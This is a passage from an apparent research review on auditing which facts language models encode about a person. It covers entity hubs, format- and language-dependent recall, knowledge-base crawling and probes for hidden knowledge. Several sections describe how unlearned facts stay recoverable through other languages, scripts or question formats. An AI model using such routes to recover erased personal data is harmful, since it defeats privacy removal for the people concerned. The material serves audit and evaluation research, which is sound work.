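The evidence on identity is somewhat less favourable to hubs. Hochman and colleagues could seldom decode an entity's full name along a main path. They inserted the name's state into a different prompt, one that lists things with short descriptions, and checked whether the model wrote the name out. This worked even less often on the alternative paths (9.1% in Llama and 6.6% in Qwen3). If recall had to pass through a clear record of the entity's identity, the test should have succeeded more often. But a signal from one neuron could be enough to direct recall and still be too little to spell out a name, so the result does not rule out a gate.

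Hochman and colleagues analysed their paths fact by fact and relation by relation, but did not compare the paths for different facts about the same person, so they did not test whether those facts share a component. They found that different relations tend to use different layers. If that also holds for neurons, a component used for every question about a person would have to be in one of the few layers that all the paths include.

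The claim that a model has a hub for Ida Holm would be refuted if undisturbed recall did not depend on that component. To test this, an auditor could reduce the component's activation within its natural range and ask many questions about her. If the answers stayed the same and no later component changed its contribution, the model was not using the supposed hub. The claim would also be refuted if the model normally recalled her birthplace and her instrument through entirely separate components.

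If a second path works only after an experimenter has blocked the usual one, the model could still use a hub every time someone asks about Holm. The clearest test would be to run the path search in Qwen2.5-7B on entities with working cells and look for paths that skip the cell's layer. Along such a path, that layer would process another entity's name, so a correct answer would show that the model can recall the fact without the cell.

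Even a route the model never normally takes can matter to an audit that checks whether knowledge is gone. How much it matters in practice depends on who can activate it. Someone using a chatbot may have no way to do so, but anyone who downloads an open model can patch its states as Hochman and colleagues did.

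## One fact, several encodings: dependence on how the question is put

Hochman and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and looked for different routes to one answer. The prompt's format may also matter, since a model might correctly complete a sentence about a capital but misjudge the same fact when it is presented as a true-or-false statement. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) tested whether a model uses the same parameters to recall a fact in every question format or different parameters for different formats.

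### Facts that appear in one format and not in another

If there is only one store, facts should spread between formats during training. Suppose a model is already competent at multiple-choice questions and then learns to complete "The capital city of France is" with "Paris". It should now also be able to pick Paris from a list of cities. Elhelo and colleagues call this co-emergence. They looked at checkpoints, copies of a model that its developers save during training. Let *E*(*f*, *t*) be the first checkpoint at which the model reliably gives fact *f* in format *t*, *E*(*f*, *t̄*) the first at which it gives the fact in any other format, and *E*(·, *t*) the first at which it is competent at format *t*. The prediction is

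$$E(f,t) \le \max\left(E(f,\bar{t}),\; E(\cdot,t)\right)$$

They tested it on 105 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, using 230 facts about capitals, official languages, landmarks, company headquarters and musicians' instruments. The six formats were completing a sentence, filling in a blank, answering an open question, choosing from four options, picking the wrong answer from a pair, and judging a statement true or false. They counted a fact as known in a format if the right answer's probability, adjusted for guessing, averaged more than 0.6 over ten wordings. They counted the model as competent at a format once a quarter of the facts were known in that format.

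Of the 1,380 pairs of fact and format, 1,031 were suitable for testing the prediction. In most of the others, the fact had first appeared in that format or the model had since lost its competence. The prediction failed for 47.9% of the testable pairs, and for 50.3% in a 32-billion-parameter version of the model. With a stricter threshold of 0.8, the larger model's failure rate dropped to 33.5%, though on fewer pairs.

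These rates probably overstate the case for separate stores. A model that knows only a quarter of the facts in a format may still be learning the format, and a fact that appears one checkpoint late counts as a failure. The prediction also failed most often for sentence completion (68.1%) and least often for multiple choice (27.7%). "The capital city of France is" has other reasonable continuations, such as "a" or "located", which take probability away from "Paris". A model with a single, good store could therefore miss the 0.6 threshold.

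A second test avoids thresholds. It splits the log-probability of the right answer into parts:

$$\log P = \text{average} + \text{fact} + \text{format} + \text{interaction} + \text{wording}$$

The fact term measures how well the model knows the fact, the format term measures how easy the format is, and the wording term measures the variation between wordings. The interaction term covers effects specific to one fact in one format, and Elhelo and colleagues argue that it should be zero if there is a single store. In the final model, the interaction accounted for 23% of the variance, compared with 35% for the fact and 39% for the wording. But a log-probability cannot rise above zero, so well-known facts score close together near that limit in an easy format while still differing in a hard one. This alone would make the interaction nonzero, even with a single store.

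### Searching for the components behind one format

To look inside the models, Elhelo and colleagues adapted a method that Bayazit and colleagues had used in 2024 to find what they called knowledge-critical subnetworks. A mask marks each MLP neuron and attention head as selected or not. The researchers trained a separate mask for each fact in each format by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{nec}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{suff}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{spec}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{spar}}$$

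Each term penalises the mask for failing one requirement:

- Necessity: switching off the selected components should reduce the right answer's probability to chance.
- Sufficiency: the researchers replace the subject's name with a placeholder such as "xx" and restore the selected components' activations from the intact prompt. The right answer should regain its original probability.
- Specificity: neither intervention should affect the same fact in other formats, or other facts in the same format.
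- Sparsity: the mask should select as few components as possible. The weight β, usually 10, sets how much this matters.

Masks for the same fact could not share components. The researchers dropped sentence completion, which does not suit chat models, and added two-step questions, such as asking for the capital of the country that contains a given landmark. They tested the finished masks on wordings they had not used in training.

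For official languages in OLMo-2-7B, switching off a mask's components cut accuracy in the target format by 29% to 89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%. Restoring the components recovered 69% to 102% of the accuracy lost to the placeholder. Two other mid-sized models showed a similar pattern. In Gemma-2-27B, accuracy in the target format fell by 10% to 93% and changed by at most 2% elsewhere.

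The masks had therefore not just isolated general machinery for a format such as multiple choice, because removing that would have damaged recall of other facts too. They had not isolated a store shared by all formats either, because removing that would have damaged recall of the same fact in the other formats.

### What the masks leave open

The training rewards a mask for avoiding shared components, so the experiment can't rule them out. Suppose a model needs one shared neuron to recall that French is France's official language, plus ten neurons for open questions and ten others for multiple choice. Removing the shared neuron would impair recall in both formats, so the specificity term would steer the search away from it. The two masks would then contain only format-specific neurons, and the results would look like those above.

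Elhelo and colleagues also trained masks that were allowed to share components. Two masks for the same fact then shared about 5% of their combined neurons, compared with 0.4% for random selections from the same layers. They interpret this as a very small shared core. But this version kept the specificity term, so it too discouraged sharing.

A search over so many neurons might also find separate sets even where no real separation exists. Elhelo and colleagues reply that they evaluated the masks on wordings and facts held back from training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends the stricter check of running the same method on randomised versions of a model and counting how often it does equally well. Dividing the wordings of one format into two arbitrary groups and training a mask for each would also help here. If those masks were also separate, the separation would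 have little to do with format.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) argues more generally that subnetworks found with learned masks are unlikely to hold up when researchers only partly switch off components, and so may not reflect how the model works.

The experiment also doesn't measure how many encodings a fact has. Where removing a mask's components cut accuracy by only 29%, the model still answered correctly most of the time, so other components must support the fact in that format. Elhelo and colleagues suggest repeating the search within one format, each time excluding the components already found.

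The choice of facts is a further limit, and perhaps the most serious one for audits. All were simple triples, and the mask experiment used only facts that a model already gave reliably in every format (17 to 51 per relation in the three main models). It therefore excluded facts that a model gives in one format but not in another, which are the ones an auditor worries about most.

### Choosing, producing and reasoning

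The masks were less clean for formats in which the model only has to choose or judge. Elhelo and colleagues measured this with an entanglement score:

$$\text{Ent} = \frac{1}{3}\left[(1 - D) + C_{\text{facts}} + C_{\text{formats}}\right]$$

*D* is the relative drop in the target format after removal, and the two *C* terms are the average changes for other facts and other formats. If removal cuts target performance by 80% and changes the others by 4% and 6%, the score is (0.20 + 0.04 + 0.06) / 3 = 0.10. The average score was 0.21 for multiple choice, picking the wrong answer, and true-or-false, and 0.11 for formats in which the model produces the answer. Because damage elsewhere was generally small, a high score mostly means that the mask failed to disable its target, which could be due to shared components or an unsuccessful search.

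The training data show a related asymmetry between producing an answer and choosing one. When the model knew a fact in a format that required producing the answer, the fact appeared on time in a given other format in 40% to 90% of cases. When the format required choosing the answer, the range was 3% to 42%. Both ranges exclude true-or-false as the second format because the model became competent at it so late. An auditor who gets a fact from an open question can therefore be fairly hopeful of getting it in multiple choice, but the reverse inference is weak. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) also reports that models can recognise answers they cannot produce.

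Reasoning step by step seems to give a model access to several encodings of a fact. Elhelo and colleagues asked Gemma-2-9B to name the countries landmarks are in, either directly or after writing out some reasoning. Removing the components for the format in use cut direct accuracy by 20% to 72%, but accuracy with reasoning by only 12% to 30%. Next, for each fact, they removed the components for another format, choosing the format whose removal did the most damage. Direct accuracy fell by at most 8%, and accuracy with reasoning by 11% to 31%. Choosing the worst case for each fact probably exaggerates the drops in this second test, but together the two results suggest that reasoning draws on components that serve other formats.

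An audit that uses only one format can therefore miss knowledge that is available in another. If a model fails an open question about Ida Holm's birthplace, the auditor should also give the model four cities to choose from, ask whether "Ida Holm was born in Bergen" is true, and let it reason before answering. The first two methods require the auditor to suggest the answer, so they help a verification audit but not a listing audit.

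How much a model seems to have forgotten after erasure also depends on how the question is put. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, trained Llama 3 8B to refuse questions about famous people. The right answer's probability fell by 58% on open questions but by only 6% in multiple choice. No single format reliably exposes the most remaining knowledge, however. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) found more forgetting on true-or-false questions than on multiple choice or filling in a blank, and little forgetting of any kind once the questions were reworded. A poorly chosen format can also mislead, since *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) describes unlearned models whose answers to open questions were malformed.

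### Could one early gate feed several encodings?

Several encodings of a fact could still depend on one hub. An entity cell in the first few layers might identify France whatever the format, and later components, some of them specialised by format, might then use that identity to produce an answer. Removing the cell would damage every format, so the masks would have excluded it. Even if the masks did share one neuron, it would barely affect their measured overlap.

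Elhelo and colleagues argue that the difference between storing a fact and reading it out does not affect their conclusion, because a read-out mechanism that works for only one fact in one format must itself encode which fact that is. This is reasonable for their claim, but the difference matters to an auditor because, if all formats share a gate, one intervention there might test them all.

An editing experiment gives some support to the idea of a shared gate. Ye and colleagues changed one MLP layer so that the state at the last token of a name, such as "Stephen King", moved towards the state for another person, such as Donald Trump. The table shows how much the probability of the right answer fell in Llama 3 8B after this edit and after refusal training.

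| Format | Refusal training | Redirecting the name |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | 58.1% | 71.5% |
| Filling in a blank | 34.0% | 59.6% |
| Open question, answered letter by letter | 19.2% | 28.7% |
| Multiple choice | 5.7% | 24.5% |

One edit at the name affected all four formats, so all four seem to use the model's internal state at the name. The effect was uneven, partly because guessing gets some multiple-choice questions right. If the questions had four options, the edit removed about 38% of the model's advantage over guessing, which is still only about half of the effect on open questions. The edit may have only partly changed the identity, or the model may have matched the options to other words in the question. Redirecting a name also supplies a competing identity, so the result does not show what removing the original identity alone would do.

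Jang and colleagues provide evidence that a model's access to a fact can depend on the form of the question, even when the training on that fact is the same. Their copy of Pythia-410M that had seen capitals only as statements could not give them after "- Capital of X:". A second copy learned the same capitals from identical statements, but had first practised on other capitals in five forms. After this practice, it was right 97.7% of the time, although "- Capital of X:" was new to it too. Accuracy was still 64% when the practice answers were wrong, and 90% when the practice was on currencies instead of capitals.

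In the copy that failed, replacing the state at the country's name had no effect, but replacing the state at the end of the prompt restored the answer. The problem therefore arose after the model had read the name, which is where we would expect it with an early shared gate. This could explain many of the co-emergence failures in OLMo, but it can't explain the masks, because a general skill with one form of question would affect every fact, not just one.

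A more direct test would be to set a working entity cell to zero and ask about its entity in all six formats. The mask experiment used OLMo-2 and Gemma 2, and Yona and colleagues did not search either model for entity cells.

### The same fact in another language

Changing the language changes a question more than changing its format does, because the name itself may look different. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, inserted 2,048 invented facts into the training data of bilingual models and varied how often each fact appeared in each language. They then fitted

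$$\text{acc}_A = \alpha + \beta_A N_A + \beta_B N_B$$

where acc<sub>*A*</sub> is accuracy on questions in language *A*, and *N<sub>A</sub>* and *N<sub>B</sub>* count the fact's appearances in the two languages. The ratio β<sub>*B*</sub>/β<sub>*A*</sub> gives the value of seeing the fact in the other language, relative to seeing it in the language of the question. Averaged over both directions, it was 0.9% for English and Arabic and 1.9% for English and Russian in models with 360 million parameters. In a 7-billion-parameter model it was 5.9%.

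This barrier can arise without differences in grammar or culture. Gaber and colleagues also trained models on two copies of English that differed only in having separate sets of tokens, and the value of the other copy was about zero. When they tied half of each token's vector to that of its match in the other copy, that value rose to 82.7%.

This matters for a hub at the name, which would have to connect "Ida Holm" in Latin script with the same name in Arabic script. The entity cell for Paris responds to several scripts, but Paris is one of the most written-about places. A model may never learn to connect the scripts for someone mentioned on only a few pages. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that how often a fact appears in the training data largely explains whether a model recalls it in a given language.

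Other experiments show more sharing. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) reports a transfer score of 39.9% from English to Persian for a model whose further training included no Persian text about the entities in question. The score is not comparable with the ratios above, and most of the facts still did not transfer.

von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026), in *Alignment without Transfer*, looked for shared neurons in bilingual models with one billion parameters. They used attribution to find a fact's 100 most influential neurons in one language, silenced them, and measured the damage to the same fact in the other language. Dividing this by the damage from silencing the second language's own neurons gives the degree of sharing. It ranged from 0.34 to 0.56 for English and French and from 0.10 to 0.33 for English and Arabic, depending on how the tokenizer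 divided its vocabulary between languages.

Silencing the neurons found for a different fact cut the right answer's probability by a factor of at least 20, while silencing 100 random neurons had almost no effect. Many of the influential neurons therefore support recall in general. Von Rad and colleagues subtracted this general damage before calculating the ratios above.

The languages seem to diverge mainly late in the model's computation. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) describes a language-independent stage of recall followed by a language-dependent one. *Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) identifies two kinds of failure. In the first, the model never forms the right answer internally in English. In the second, it forms the right answer but fails to convert it into the output language.

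An auditor can partly get around the second kind of failure. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, taught Qwen2.5-7B facts about invented authors in English and then asked about them in German. The model's score rose by 61 points when they told it to answer in English, so it must have been able to retrieve the English facts from the German question. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) found that exploring several languages recovers facts that are missed when exploring only one.

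### Forgetting that stays in one language

Engineers who remove a fact in one language often leave it available in others. In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Dehghanpour Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) tested ten languages and found that forgetting mostly stayed in the language used for unlearning. Xiang and colleagues found that the effect also depended on the direction. Unlearning in English cut the Turkish score for facts taught in Turkish from 99 to 44, while unlearning in Turkish cut the English score for facts taught in English only from 93 to 77.

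The largest test covers 174 combinations of language and script. In *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) taught models facts in one language, then removed them in the same language with three unlearning methods. They compared the results with retain-only models, which had never learned the facts. In the table, 100% removal means the right answer became as unlikely as in a retain-only model.

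| Method | Removal in the original language | Question in another language, answer in the original | Question and answer in another language | Access left in the worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97.2% | 91.0% | 81.8% | 49.2% |
| GradDiff | 99.7% | 96.4% | 110.5% | 26.2% |
| RMU | 100.2% | 91.1% | 63.5% | 75.4% |

An auditor who tested RMU only in the original language would have found complete removal, although about three-quarters of the access remained in the worst language. GradDiff's figure of 110.5% does not show a return to ignorance either, because the model gives the right answer a lower probability than an untrained model would.

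Changing the script of a question can bring a fact back. In one example, Skow and colleagues removed a fact about an invented author using Hindi questions written in Latin letters. The probability of the right answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001 for that version of the question, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when they asked it in the usual Hindi script. If both versions pass through a shared gate, the unlearning cannot have disabled it. Xiang and colleagues found that unlearning mainly changed the later layers and left the early and middle ones largely intact. So when a fact survives in another language, the model may have an early hub that the unlearning never reached.

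## Listing by asking, and the facts that questions miss

In all the experiments above, the researchers already knew the facts they were looking for. Hochman and colleagues, for example, knew that Angela Merkel's mother tongue is German before they searched for the layers that recall it. A listing audit starts with only a name. At present, the only method that turns a name into a long list of facts is to ask the model about that name, then about everything it mentions in its answers.

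### From one name to a hundred million facts

Cohen, Geva and colleagues (2023), in *Crawling The Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models*, tried this on a version of GPT-3. They gave the model an entity's name, asked which relations apply to the entity, then asked for the object of each relation. For Alan Turing and "educated at", the model gave King's College and Sherborne School. They also asked using other names for the entity and other wordings of the relation, kept only answers that at least two wordings of the relation produced, and showed the model examples in which the right reply was "Don't know". On 100 test entities, 83% of the resulting facts were correct, compared with 55% without these precautions.

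Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, simplified the procedure enough to run it on millions of names. They called the result GPTKB, a knowledge base made entirely from a model's answers. It began with one name, Vannevar Bush, an early advocate of linked documents:

1. Ask the model for everything it knows about the name, as triples.
2. Ask the model which of the objects are named things, such as MIT, and which are plain values, such as a date.
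3. Put the names that have not come up before in a queue.
4. Take the next name from the queue and start again.

The choice of starting name hardly matters, because well-known entities are closely linked. The crawl reached MIT in one step from Bush, Alan Turing in two and Kyoto in three. The researchers stopped it after ten layers, when it had asked GPT-4o-mini about 5.8 million names. The model returned nothing for half of them.

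Two later versions used stronger models. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) questioned GPT-4.1, and *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) questioned GPT-5.1 to build GPTKB 2.0.

| | GPTKB | GPTKB v1.5 | GPTKB 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model questioned | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
| Facts | 101 million | 100 million | 38.4 million |
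| Entities | 2.9 million | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
| Facts per entity | 35 | 16 | 24 |
| Running time | 27 hours | 18 days | 70 days |
| Cost of queries | $3,500 | $14,136 | $6,992 |

Facts per entity is the second row divided by the third. The GPTKB 2.0 paper itself gives an average of 38.4, which would fit a total of about one million entities. That average may leave out names that were still waiting in the queue.

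These averages are a poor measure of how much a model knows about a typical entity, because the prompt influences the length of the answer. The suggested length is 50 to 100 facts or more for very popular subjects and "5 or 10" for less popular ones. In the first GPTKB, 860,000 entities have 10 facts, 66,000 have 50, and most of the others have close to 10 or 50. If a model lists ten facts about Ida Holm, the number may come from the prompt.

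A crawl that starts from someone famous may also never reach Holm. It finds a person only when their name appears in the model's answer about something else, and models often give a link in only one direction. Of 318,000 facts about spouses in the first GPTKB, only 8,000 also appear in reverse. A model's answer about Holm might include the orchestra she plays in, while its answer about the orchestra leaves her out. An auditor who has her name can start the crawl from it, but that doesn't help someone looking for people whom nobody has thought to ask about.

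People who share a name cause another difficulty. The first two versions of GPTKB treated each name as one entity, so they would put the facts about two people called Ida Holm in one record. GPTKB 2.0 attaches a short description to each name, such as "the capital of the German state of Bavaria" for Munich, to keep the city apart from the film *Munich*. Without this step, it would have merged 131,990 entities with others of the same name. In the researchers' checks, it matched 98 of 100 mentions with the same name to the right entity, and 91 of 100 mentions under a different name. In a reply to an access request, a wrong match would give one person's data to another.

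### True, plausible and invented entries

Checking such a list is harder than producing it. For the first GPTKB, Hu and colleagues searched the web for a sample of 1,000 facts and had a second model compare each fact with the search results. The second model classified 31% as true, 61% as plausible but unconfirmed, 1% as implausible and 7% as false. Some entities were invented, such as the fictional characters "Officer K.I.T.T. XV" and "Officer K.I.T.T. XVI", and the crawl included further questions about them.

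In the GPT-4.1 version, 75.5% of the sampled facts were true and 19.5% false. For GPTKB 2.0, human checkers found 94.5% of 200 facts true and 2% false, and an automated check of 1,000 facts found 92.8% true. Part of the improvement comes from how the facts were checked. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) reports that when the automated judge did not see the subject's description, the share of facts judged true fell to 80% and the share judged false rose from 0.5% to 7.7%.

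Claims become harder to check as the crawl moves towards obscure subjects. In *LLMPEDIA*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had three models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, following the links in each article to new subjects. In a random sample of GPT-5-mini's articles, evidence supported 68.4% of the claims and contradicted 1.2%, while the remaining 30.5% could not be settled. The share of supported claims fell from 94% one link from the starting point to 56% six links away, although the share of false claims stayed at 2% or below.

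Many of the unsettled claims may be true. For an article on the annual meeting of a linguistics association, Wikipedia supported four of ten claims and left six unsettled. A wider web search then confirmed five of those six. If the subject is a private person, she may be the only one who can say which entries are right.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that such lists give only "lower bounds" on a model's factual knowledge, since a better prompt might bring out more. Only the true entries count toward such a bound. The first GPTKB does not show that GPT-4o-mini knows at least 101 million facts, because the check confirmed fewer than a third of the sample. Cohen and colleagues report how many correct facts they found but not what share of the model's knowledge these represent, because nobody has a complete list of what the model knows. Saeed and Razniewski warn that a fact's absence from an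 article is not evidence that the model lacks it.

### How far two runs agree

Repeating the procedure would add no true facts to a complete list. Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini about Vannevar Bush 100 times with the same prompt. It gave about 21 facts per run in 52 of the runs and about 38 per run in another 32. Together, the 52 shorter lists contained 79 distinct entries, some of which stated the same fact in different words. Each short list held only about a quarter of these entries.

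Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, repeated whole crawls. They restricted the method to three topics and ran it ten times on each with GPT-4.1-mini. To compare the entities in two runs, *A* and *B*, they used the Jaccard similarity, the number of entities in both lists divided by the number in at least one:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

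They also measured how many entities in one run had at least a very close match in the other, such as a different spelling of the same name.

| Topic | Average entities per run | Jaccard similarity | Entities with a close match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancient Babylon | 1,670 | 0.33 | 58% |
| *The Big Bang Theory* (television series) | 163 | 0.41 | 61% |
| DAX 40 (German share index) | 274 | 0.51 | 69% |

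Two lists of equal length with a similarity of 0.33 share half of their entries. An auditor who ran the Babylon crawl once would therefore miss about half of the names that a second run would produce, or about two-fifths after allowing for different spellings. The auditor could not detect this from the lengths of the lists, which varied much less than the contents, with a standard deviation of only about 200 entities for Babylon.

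Individual entries were even less stable. The number of facts about King Hammurabi ranged from 14 to 40 across the ten runs. For the Celestial Bull, a figure from Babylonian myth, two runs gave the same seven facts and the other eight gave none. If Ida Holm's entry varied like the Bull's, a single run would have a one-in-five chance of finding anything about her.

Her entry may well be unstable. The Jaccard similarity for Babylon was 0.51 for the most popular quarter of the entities in Wikidata but only 0.22 for those not in Wikidata. These figures also cover invented entities, which we expect to vary from run to run.

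The lists differed even though Giordano and Razniewski had set the model's randomness to zero. Raising the randomness or starting from another entity made almost no difference to how well the lists agreed. The language of the prompt mattered far more. Runs in ten languages had a similarity of only 0.06 after translation into English, although translation errors probably lowered that figure.

A crawl that stops by itself has not necessarily retrieved everything the model can produce on the topic. It stops when the latest answers contain no new names. All 30 runs in the table stopped, yet they produced different lists. In contrast, a crawl of Llama 4 Scout on ancient Babylon was still running after 96 hours, with about 440,000 entities and 2.5 million facts, most of them invented. The crawls that aimed to cover every topic have never stopped by themselves.

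An auditor can combine several runs, but has to choose between stability and coverage. Giordano and Razniewski kept only the facts that appeared in at least three of the ten runs, which gave a more stable list. That rule would remove everything about the Celestial Bull. A listing audit should keep every fact that appears in any run, because it is most likely to miss rare facts, even though this also collects more claims the model made up.

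### Estimating what is still missing

Repetition also helps estimate how many new facts further repetition would find. If most facts on the combined list have come up many times, it will probably find few new ones, but if many have come up only once, it will probably find more. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many species they have not yet seen.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, applied it to language models. If *n<sub>s</sub>* is the number of items that have appeared exactly *s* times, they estimate the number of new items that further questioning would produce as

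$$\hat{N}_{\text{unseen}} = h_1 n_1 + h_2 n_2 + \cdots + h_k n_k$$

The weights *h* depend on how much more questioning the estimate covers. If the next round is as long as the first, the weights alternate in sign, starting near +1 and −1 and then shrinking. Suppose an auditor asks about Ida Holm 100 times, and 30 facts appear once, 10 appear twice, 4 appear three times and the rest more than six times. With *k* = 6, the formula predicts that asking another 100 times would yield about 23 new facts.

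Li and colleagues asked nine models to name mathematical theorems and human diseases, thousands of times each. ChatGPT-4o named 702 different theorems, and the formula estimated that it knew 1,189. They report that models typically express 20% to 50% of what they know, but the figures in their main table range from 19% to 100%.

The estimate covers only what the same prompt would eventually bring out. By this measure, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters knows more theorems (1,331) than ChatGPT-4o, though the small model probably just varied its answers more. Facts that a model gives only in another language or question format would not count. Li and colleagues also removed invented items by looking them up in reference works, which an auditor could seldom do for facts about a private person. So the method can give an auditor a reason to keep asking, but a low estimate can't show that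 the list is complete.

In *Probing the Knowledge Boundary*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) stop questioning a model when new answers become rare, for example when a round brings fewer than three new items. They acknowledge that the total depends on the questioning procedure as well as on the model.

### Facts that a model encodes but does not recall

Repeating a question cannot detect a fact that no version of the question elicits, so a researcher needs another way to show that the fact is in the model. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* prompts the model with the context in which the fact probably first appeared during training. Its test set, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions about each.

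One of the facts is that the band Oasis played its first concert at the Boardwalk club. The researchers test whether a model encodes a fact like this by giving it the article up to where the answer appears, typically about 100 words, and letting it continue. They also try the same passage with a direct question in place of its last sentence. They test whether the model can recall the fact by removing the passage and asking four questions, two about where Oasis first played and two about which band first played at the Boardwalk.

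The model answers each question eight times, and *g*(*q*) is the share of its gradable answers to question *q* that are correct. If *E<sub>f</sub>* contains the two tests with the passage and *Q<sub>f</sub>* the four questions without it, the definitions are

$$\text{encoded: } g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for some } q \in E_f \qquad\quad \text{known: } g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for every } q \in Q_f$$

The researchers tested 13 models and graded more than four million answers. The strongest, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without thinking (writing out intermediate reasoning before the answer), these models did not know a quarter to a third of them. In models designed for it, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they encoded but did not otherwise know. Even with thinking, the strongest models still did not know 11% to 12% of all the facts.

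Gemini-3-Pro encoded obscure facts almost as often as popular ones but recalled them much less often. It encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 85% of the encoded facts in the first group and only 63% in the second. Thinking added 20 percentage points for the obscure facts and 11 for the popular ones. An auditor asking about a little-known person should therefore turn thinking on.

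Even with default thinking, a model may not recall everything it knows. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models do not reason their best by default when recalling facts, and that further training can improve this.

Part of the gap between "encoded" and "known" facts comes from how the terms are defined. A fact counts as encoded after one success out of two, but as known only if the model passes all four questions. An auditor listing what a model knows needs to get each fact only once. GPT-5 knew 83% of its encoded facts when the questions asked for the item that came later in the text, and 74% when they asked for the item that came first. Asking only in the easier direction would have missed 17% of the encoded facts, a smaller loss than one would expect from the headline figures.

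However, the auditor cannot always choose the easier direction. If the only page about Holm says "The orchestra's new cellist is Ida Holm", asking which orchestra she plays in is the harder direction, because the page mentions the orchestra before her. Models did about as well in both directions on multiple-choice questions, but the auditor would have to include the right orchestra among the options.

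WikiProfile also depends on having the original text. An outside auditor rarely has the training page that mentions a private person, and an auditor who does have it already has the fact. But the company that trained the model could search its training data for Holm's name and have the model continue each passage from just before a fact about her. This would miss pages that refer to her without naming her, but it would test for facts that no one had thought to ask about. It could be a more practical way to list the model's facts about her than looking for a hub.

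### Right answers that a model never gives

Some facts may stay hidden even when an auditor asks the right question a thousand times. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of three models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, with what can be read from their internal states. Each of the roughly 1,700 questions was about someone's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author.

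For each question they collected 1,000 answers from the model, added the right answer if it was not among them, and marked each answer as right or wrong. Then they scored all the answers in several ways. A good scoring method should put right answers above wrong ones, so the measure of knowledge for a question *q* is

$$K_q = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer has the higher score}}{\text{all pairs of one right and one wrong answer}}$$

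The external scores use only the model's output probabilities. One is the probability of the answer, another adjusts that for length, and a third is the probability that the model outputs "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score comes from a probe that uses the model's hidden state after the question and a proposed answer to estimate whether the answer is correct. The researchers trained the probe on other questions, mostly ones that the model could answer.

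A question about who manufactures the Volvo B58, a bus, shows the difference. BMW makes an engine also called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. It never produced the full answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 attempts. The example has two right answers and four wrong ones, so there are eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Ranking by probability ordered three pairs correctly, asking for "True" ordered five, and the internal score ordered all eight.

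On average, the internal score for *K* was 40% higher than the best external one in relative terms, as 0.70 is to 0.50. The difference ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. Asking for "True" was always the best external method, so an auditor who has only the model's output can recover part of the difference by proposing answers and asking the model to judge them.

The most striking cases are right answers that a model never produced. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. When the researchers added the right answer themselves, the probe ranked it above every wrong one for 9% of all the questions. That share fell to 7.2% when they counted only cases where the model gave the right answer a probability below 1%. Repeated questioning would almost never bring these facts out, and the formula for unseen items could not count them either.

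A high rank does not quite prove that the model knows the fact. The wrong answers came from the model and the added answer came from a database, so the probe might rank the added one higher for some other reason, such as its wording. Adding a false answer that was also from the database and never produced by the model would show how often this happens. If false answers rarely ranked first, the case for hidden knowledge would be much stronger. The models were also small, and *Inside-Out* used only one wording of each question. A different wording or time to think might have led the models to produce some of the missing answers.

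The probe also has to be given candidate answers. When Gekhman and colleagues used it to choose among 1,000 of the model's own answers, accuracy rose only from 21.2%, for the model's usual answer, to 23.7%. Adding the right answer to the choices raised it to 32%. To look for Ida Holm's birthplace, an auditor could score a list of the world's towns and pick the highest. Some town would score highest even if the model had no information about her, so the auditor would also need to know what scores to expect in that case. For her spouse there are about eight billion candidates, and for an incident in her life there is no list of candidates to score.

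### What a hub would have to add

Reading a hub should be judged against repeated questioning rather than a single prompt. An auditor can ask about Ida Holm hundreds of times, in several languages and formats, with thinking on, and keep every fact that comes up. This works even on models whose internals are not public. Reading a hub requires the model's weights and specialist work. To justify that effort, it should find true facts that repeated questioning misses, without the auditor having to name the relation or propose the answer, and it should add few false entries. The auditor could claim that the list is complete only if the hub were also the only route to the facts, which is doubtful given the redundant paths described above.

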